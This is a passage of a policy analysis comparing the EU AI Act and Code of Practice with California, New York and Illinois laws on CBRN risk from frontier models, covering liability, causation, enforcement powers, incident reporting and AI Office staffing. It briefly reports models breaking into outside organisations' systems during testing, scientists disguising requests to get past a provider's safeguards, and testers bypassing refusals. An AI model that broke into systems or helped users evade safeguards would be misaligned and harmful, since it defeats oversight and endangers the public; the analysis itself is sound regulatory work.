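A victim seeking compensation from a US developer would rely mainly on general tort law, the rules on civil wrongs. California's basic negligence rule, section 1714(a) of its Civil Code, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* analysis describes this rule as existing law.

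The victim would have to prove that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. A deliberate crime by someone else makes causation harder to prove, though it does not always excuse a defendant who should have foreseen the crime. All three state laws leave existing rights and remedies in place.

They may also help victims indirectly. A framework that describes how a model could assist a biological attack is evidence that its developer foresaw such an attack. If the developer broke a published promise, that could help show a lack of care. In its defense, a developer could point to full compliance, and in New York it could also cite the express provision that others may be responsible.

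The EU also handles compensation separately from the AI Act. Member states must apply the Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault and expressly covers software. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If technical complexity makes the link excessively difficult to prove, a court presumes it once the person shows that it is likely, and the manufacturer can try to disprove it.

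The directive also prevents a manufacturer from reducing its liability just because a third party's act contributed to the damage. On this point it may favour victims more than New York's law does. However, the victim of a CBRN attack would first have to show that the model was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. The developer would probably reply that the attacker used information, which is not a product according to the directive's preamble. No court has yet decided whether a model's tailored advice counts as information in this sense or as the behaviour of software.

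### The two approaches side by side

The table compares the EU's Act and Code with the definition and duties in the three current state laws.

| | EU | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model significantly lowers barriers or increases potential impact | A foreseeable and material risk that the model's expert-level help contributes to a very harmful incident |
| Baseline | Not stated in the Code; the Act points to less advanced models | Not stated, but information already public outside foundation models does not count |
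| Who might do harm | Malicious actors of any skill, and people who cause accidents | Anyone who gets expert-level help with a weapon |
| Harm threshold | No figure, but a significant impact on the Union market | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| Causal link | The model could enable attacks or accidents | The developer's activities would materially contribute to the harm |
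| Timing | Assessment before release and afterwards | Published assessment by the time of release; report after an incident |
| Sanction | Up to 3% of global turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation; in New York and Illinois, up to $3 million for later ones |

The sanctions differ greatly in size. For a company with an annual turnover of 20 billion euros, the EU maximum is 600 million euros, or 3% of turnover. A single $1 million state penalty is 0.2% of revenue for a company that barely qualifies as a large frontier developer, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

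The approaches also cover different models. The states regulate models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would normally be subject to duties in the EU but not in the three states, even if it gave attackers expert-level help. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier might pose a catastrophic risk in future and might then require further legislation.

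### A model that helps novices, with no attack

Suppose a developer tests its model on a harmless task that stands in for part of a dangerous one. Twelve of 100 novices succeed with the internet alone, and 30 of 100 succeed with the model. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Nobody has used the model for an attack, and perhaps nobody will.

If the developer has signed the Code, it must consider the result as evidence of a lower barrier when it justifies the release to the AI Office. The developer might argue that 18 extra successes in 100 are not "significant", because the real task has other steps that would defeat most novices. The Code gives no number that would refute this, but the AI Office can examine the argument and disagree.

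The state definition raises different questions about the same result. The trial shows that the model helped, but not that the help was expert-level. Because the task was harmless, the trial also does not show whether a weapon made with such help could injure more than 50 people. The developer would need expert judgement on both points, and on whether a real attacker is likely enough to use the model for the risk to be "material".

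The developer's transparency report must summarise the results of its risk assessment, even if it concludes that the risk is too low to be catastrophic in the statutory sense. If it concludes that the risk is catastrophic, its framework must also explain how it applies safeguards. A materially false statement about the risk is a violation unless it was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that privately considered its model dangerous but publicly called it safe could therefore face a penalty even if no attack occurred.

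The EU and state approaches both apply before harm occurs. They differ more in who can overrule the developer. The European Commission can find the safeguards inadequate and order corrective measures. In California, the Attorney General has to show that the company failed to disclose something, misled the public or broke its own rules. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would have forbidden the release of a model with an unreasonable risk, but SB 53 does not.

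The public may learn more from the state laws than from the Code. The state laws require publication, with redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety, while a Signatory to the Code sends its full Model Report to the AI Office confidentially.

### An attack with a disputed cause

Suppose someone uses the model and then carries out an attack that seriously injures 80 people. The attacker had some scientific training and also used textbooks. The developer says the attacker would have succeeded without the model.

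Tests might support either side. For example, experts might agree that, of 100 people like the attacker, 10 would have succeeded without the model and 15 with it. The model would then have raised the chance of success by half. But 10 of the 15 who succeed with the model would have succeeded anyway, so the probability that it made the difference in this case would be 5 in 15, or about 33%. If a court asked whether the attack would more likely than not have failed without the model, the developer would win.

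On this reasoning, a model has to more than double the chance of success before it becomes the probable cause of any one attack. The 1.4-fold advantage that Hong and colleagues estimated for individual laboratory tasks would give a probability of about 29% that the model caused a given attack. A model with many users could therefore cause many additional attacks, although no one could prove that it was decisive in any single case.

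"Materially contribute" may avoid this result, because a contribution need not be decisive. The developer could still argue that a modest increase was not material, or that the model gave the attacker only information that was already public. Chat records would help settle this if they showed the attacker stuck on a problem that the model then solved.

Under the state laws, a dispute over causation affects the duty to report. One kind of critical safety incident is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which requires a material contribution. California gives the developer 15 days from "discovering" the incident, and a company that sincerely denies any contribution could say it has discovered nothing. That argument is harder to make in New York and Illinois, where the 72-hour period can start once the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred.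 The developer may therefore have to report before anyone has settled the cause.

If the attack had injured 45 people, it would probably not have been reportable on this ground, even with clear evidence that the model was decisive. Some other grounds have no minimum number of casualties. For example, an attack with a stolen model can be reportable if the theft results in a single injury.

In the EU, whether a provider complied with Article 55 does not depend on how much its model contributed to the attack. The AI Office can ask what the provider tested, what it found and which safeguards it chose, and the answers would be the same if the attack had failed. Causation does matter for the separate duty to report serious incidents, but an indirect link is enough. In both Europe and the United States, a victim's claim for compensation would still depend largely on the disputed cause.

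### Certainty and coverage

The best argument for the EU definition is that it makes developers deal with a dangerous capability without first predicting a disaster of a particular size. Developers can test for capability before release, whereas evidence about a model's part in an attack comes late and may never be conclusive. The definition also covers smaller attacks, accidents, and help that falls short of an expert's. Its weakness is the word "significantly", because a provider may not know whether an 18-point improvement on a test counts until the AI Office objects, and the potential fine is large.

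Defenders of the state definition can argue that companies should know in advance what a law with serious consequences covers. With a fixed figure, companies can focus on attacks that could overwhelm a city's hospitals instead of assessing every hazardous chemical. A fixed figure also makes it harder for a regulator to interpret the definition too broadly or for a company to interpret it too narrowly.

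But the figure sets only how severe the harm must be. A developer still has to judge whether a risk is "foreseeable" and "material", whether the model's help is "expert-level", and whether its contribution would be "material". These words leave about as much room for disagreement as "significantly" does. The boundary is clear for a weapon that could plainly never harm more than a few people, but much less clear for a model that might give modest help with a very destructive one.

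The AI Office could use the figure without excluding smaller attacks, such as one with 45 victims, from the definition. In guidance on the Code, it could presume that a model's help is significant if it would foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident, and leave smaller harms to be assessed case by case. Providers would then know at least one situation in which they could not call the help insignificant.

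## From August 2026: how the Commission enforces the duty to assess CBRN risk

Until the AI Office issues guidance of that kind, the meaning of "significant" will depend on how the European Commission treats individual providers. The Commission's enforcement powers over them began on 2 August 2026. When it announced the start of enforcement, it listed CBRN incidents first among the large-scale harms that providers of the most advanced models must address.

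### The Commission's powers

| Article | What it allows | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | The scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model | The panel suspects a concrete risk at Union level, or thinks the model belongs in the systemic-risk class |
| 91 | The Commission can request documents and information from a provider | It needs them to assess compliance, or the panel needs them for its work |
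| 92 | The AI Office can evaluate a model itself | The provider's information is insufficient, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | The Commission can request mitigation, or have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | For mitigation, an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern |
| 101 | The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

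Under Article 92, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the AI Office can test a model to investigate a systemic risk without first asking the provider for information. It can do so "in particular" after an alert from the panel. If panel members suspected that a new model gave novices serious help with a biological weapon, the Office could consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board and begin testing.

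*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on 10 August 2026, lets the European Commission demand the same access to a model that a provider gives its own employees. This can include the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the means to inspect and change its state while it runs. With such access, testers can get past a model's refusals and find out what information it can provide. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the tests. A provider that saw the questions could train its next model to do well on them, and some questions about weapons are too sensitive to leave on a company's servers.

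The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contract they had with a provider in the previous 12 months, but such a contract does not automatically disqualify them. Automatic disqualification might leave nobody to appoint for CBRN work, since the few qualified organisations may well have worked for developers.

The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and it has made a preliminary finding that the provider infringed the Act. It could not use this power against a dangerous model whose provider had done everything the Act requires. That case is mostly theoretical, because a provider that released a model posing an urgent risk of mass casualties would probably have failed to mitigate some risk as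 the Act requires.

### What a breach consists of

The Commission can fine a provider even if nobody has used its model for an attack. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, lists grounds that include infringing the Act, ignoring an information request or answering it misleadingly, failing to carry out a measure under Article 93, and withholding access for an evaluation.

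A provider that infringed the Act over CBRN risk would normally be infringing Article 55. If the provider released a model with advanced knowledge of biology but never tested what people could do with it, it would have failed to assess the risk. If the provider knew that the model gave novices substantial help and released it without safeguards, it would have failed to mitigate the risk. The provider would also break the law if it learned that its model had led to a death and told nobody.

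It is much harder to prove negligence when a provider assessed the risk but reached a questionable conclusion than to establish that a test is missing or an answer is false. Suppose the provider ran an uplift study comparing its model with a search engine, judged the difference insignificant and explained why. The AI Office might have preferred another baseline, but the Code does not name one, so the provider can argue that it took reasonable care. If the Commission ever fines a provider over CBRN risk, the first fine will therefore probably be for an omission or a false statement.

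A Signatory that departed from the Code would have to show that it had met Article 55 in some other way, though breaking the Code is not a separate ground for a fine.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. It has five years to act, starting when the conduct ends if it was ongoing. Each investigative step, even a request for information, restarts the five years, but the total normally cannot exceed ten. The long period suits CBRN risk because a skipped test may come to light only when later research shows what the model could do.

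### The first requests for information

The AI Office began with information requests in late August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An article on Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right because a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests by 26 August (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). 29 August was a Saturday, and the confusion may come from a LinkedIn post that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology (The Star 2026, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*).

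The letters were almost certainly binding, although their title, "Simple request for information", makes them sound optional. In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but must answer one that the Commission makes by formal decision. Mondaq describes a similar distinction for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, but the article on models contains no such distinction. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 91*, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 provides for a fine if it does not. Agence Europe also reported that Virkkunen had said in advance that information requests "will become mandatory" in August.

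According to Mondaq, the Commission sent two sets of requests. One, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries and had not taken part in informal compliance dialogues. The other, on safety and security, went to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission did not identify the recipients at the time. Virkkunen said the Commission had not questioned every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

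The safety requests covered how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or other AI systems. They also covered what access developers give external evaluators, how developers follow up the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. No published account mentions a question specifically about CBRN risk, but the answers are relevant to it. An evaluator's warning about a biological capability achieves little if the developer ignores it, and monitoring may be the only way to notice someone working towards a weapon by asking innocent-looking questions over several weeks.

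According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Euronews reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about incidents in which their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during testing. Both companies had briefed the Commission by the end of July, The Financial Express reported, but the AI Office judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. This was probably not a second round of requests, because the subjects Virkkunen described (security, external evaluation and monitoring) match those of the August requests.

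Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers those incidents. This matters for CBRN risk because developers often test models without their usual safeguards before release. If the Act did not cover that stage, the AI Office could do little about a model that was dangerous only inside the company. Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development, which supports the Commission's position.

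As of early December 2026, there is no public record of the Commission opening formal proceedings against a provider of general-purpose AI models, compelling an evaluation or imposing a fine. The Commission has therefore not yet had to defend any interpretation of the CBRN definition.

### Reporting a serious incident

Commitment 9 of the Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, the only duty for which causation matters. A Signatory must report to the AI Office within 10 days if its model "directly or indirectly" led to a person's death, and within 15 days if it led to serious harm to someone's health. It must report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model, within 5 days.

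The period starts when the Signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough. Suppose an outbreak begins on 1 March, and police tell a provider on 20 April that the person responsible used its chatbot to plan it. The provider has until 30 April to file a first report, even if it believes the person could have caused the outbreak without the chatbot.

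It is unclear how remote an indirect link can be. If an attacker learned basic chemistry from a model two years earlier, the model contributed to the attack, as a school chemistry course would have. A sensible limit would be to count only answers that related to the attack or to the materials used in it. A Signatory in doubt can report early and explain its doubts, because the report has to set out the chain of events and the Signatory can add to it later.

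### Blocked attempts and near misses

In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models that included five cases of possible biological misuse. They involved research on dangerous viruses and toxins, according to Axadle Times. The users had bypassed Anthropic's regional access restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Anthropic banned their accounts and used its findings to improve its safeguards. It described the users as working scientists, said it could not determine their intentions with certainty, and did not claim they meant harm. Axadle Times introduces the cases as attempts to develop biological weapons, which goes further than Anthropic did.

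Nobody is known to have died or suffered harm as a result, so the cases do not appear to be serious incidents and the deadlines in Commitment 9 do not apply. They could still be near misses, which have no reporting deadline of their own under the Code. When a Signatory reports a serious incident, it includes any connected patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses.

In ordinary usage, a near miss is an event that could easily have caused serious harm. A refused question is not a near miss, because the safeguard worked and the user gained nothing. A case where a user received useful help for weeks before the provider noticed fits the description much better. Whether Anthropic's five cases were near misses therefore depends on how much its models had helped the users before it banned their accounts.

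The Code's clause on lower barriers requires a malicious actor, but its definition of CBRN risk also covers accidents, so the uncertainty about intent matters less. A well-meaning scientist who hides dangerous work from a model's safeguards may also be hiding it from the people who check a laboratory's precautions. That could be a near miss for an accident even if nobody planned an attack.

Anthropic might still have to update a Model Report because of the cases. If it had justified a release by assuming its filters would catch disguised requests, evidence that several scientists got past them would undermine that justification.

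Virkkunen responded to the report by calling for international cooperation. She told reporters in Dublin that "global rules are really needed here" and described cyber and biological risks as very serious. The argument for global rules is reasonable because the users had evaded regional restrictions. In her reported remarks, she did not say whether the Commission wants to hear about such cases directly.

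There is a good case for requiring providers to report the more serious near misses. CBRN attacks are so rare that near misses may be the best evidence regulators can get from actual use. But a duty to report every blocked request would overwhelm the AI Office. If a filter stopped one in 10,000 of a company's 100 million daily conversations, that company alone would file 10,000 reports a day. A more practical rule would cover cases where users evaded safeguards and obtained substantial help with dangerous work. Even without a new Code, the AI Office can request this information under Article 91 where it needs it to assess compliance.

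### Joint forecasts

Signatories also plan to jointly forecast the specified systemic risks, including CBRN risk. Each company defines its own tiers, so the estimates in their separate Frameworks do not show when models in general will lower a particular barrier.

In a joint forecast, every company could predict the same event, such as when novices using a leading model will reliably complete a specified harmless laboratory task. If two companies answered 2027 and a third answered 2032, the AI Office could ask what the third knew or had overlooked. Agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed, because the companies rely on similar tests and all have an interest in selling their models. Forecasts from independent biologists would be a useful check.

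### Whether the AI Office has enough people

The Commission can request mitigation under Article 93 only after an evaluation, so its capacity to evaluate models limits how often it can use that power. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain that found the projected staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

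A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to these two teams, they would have 110 staff between them, 50 below Pour Demain's figure.

If the Code's drafters were right to expect 5 to 15 providers of models with systemic risk, the current safety team has two to eight people for each, which makes the shortage look less severe. But those people have to cover all four specified risks, and few are likely to be specialists in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

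The Commission relies on outside experts as well as its own staff. Contractors are building and running evaluations for it, and the scientific panel has 60 independent experts. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, partly to support model testing. The AI Office intends to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers, which can produce information faster than formal proceedings. Mätzler, who saw the Office's approach from the providers' side before August, calls it very cooperative.

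This outside help is most valuable for technical work. A contractor can measure how many novices complete a task with a model, but Commission officials have to decide whether the result shows a breach and defend that decision in court. Dialogue works only if companies volunteer enough information, and the AI Office thought OpenAI and Anthropic had not done so after the summer's hacking incidents. The AI Office's new whistleblower tool could help, because employees may know that their company skipped a CBRN test when nobody outside does.

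Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which is also a Commission contractor, told Soares that the AI Office should focus on the few providers with the most capable models. She suggested it might start with cyber risk, but warned against neglecting biological risk just because there had been no visible "warning shot". The first safety requests followed well-publicised hacking incidents, but the AI Office will have to start making requests about CBRN risk before a comparable event occurs.
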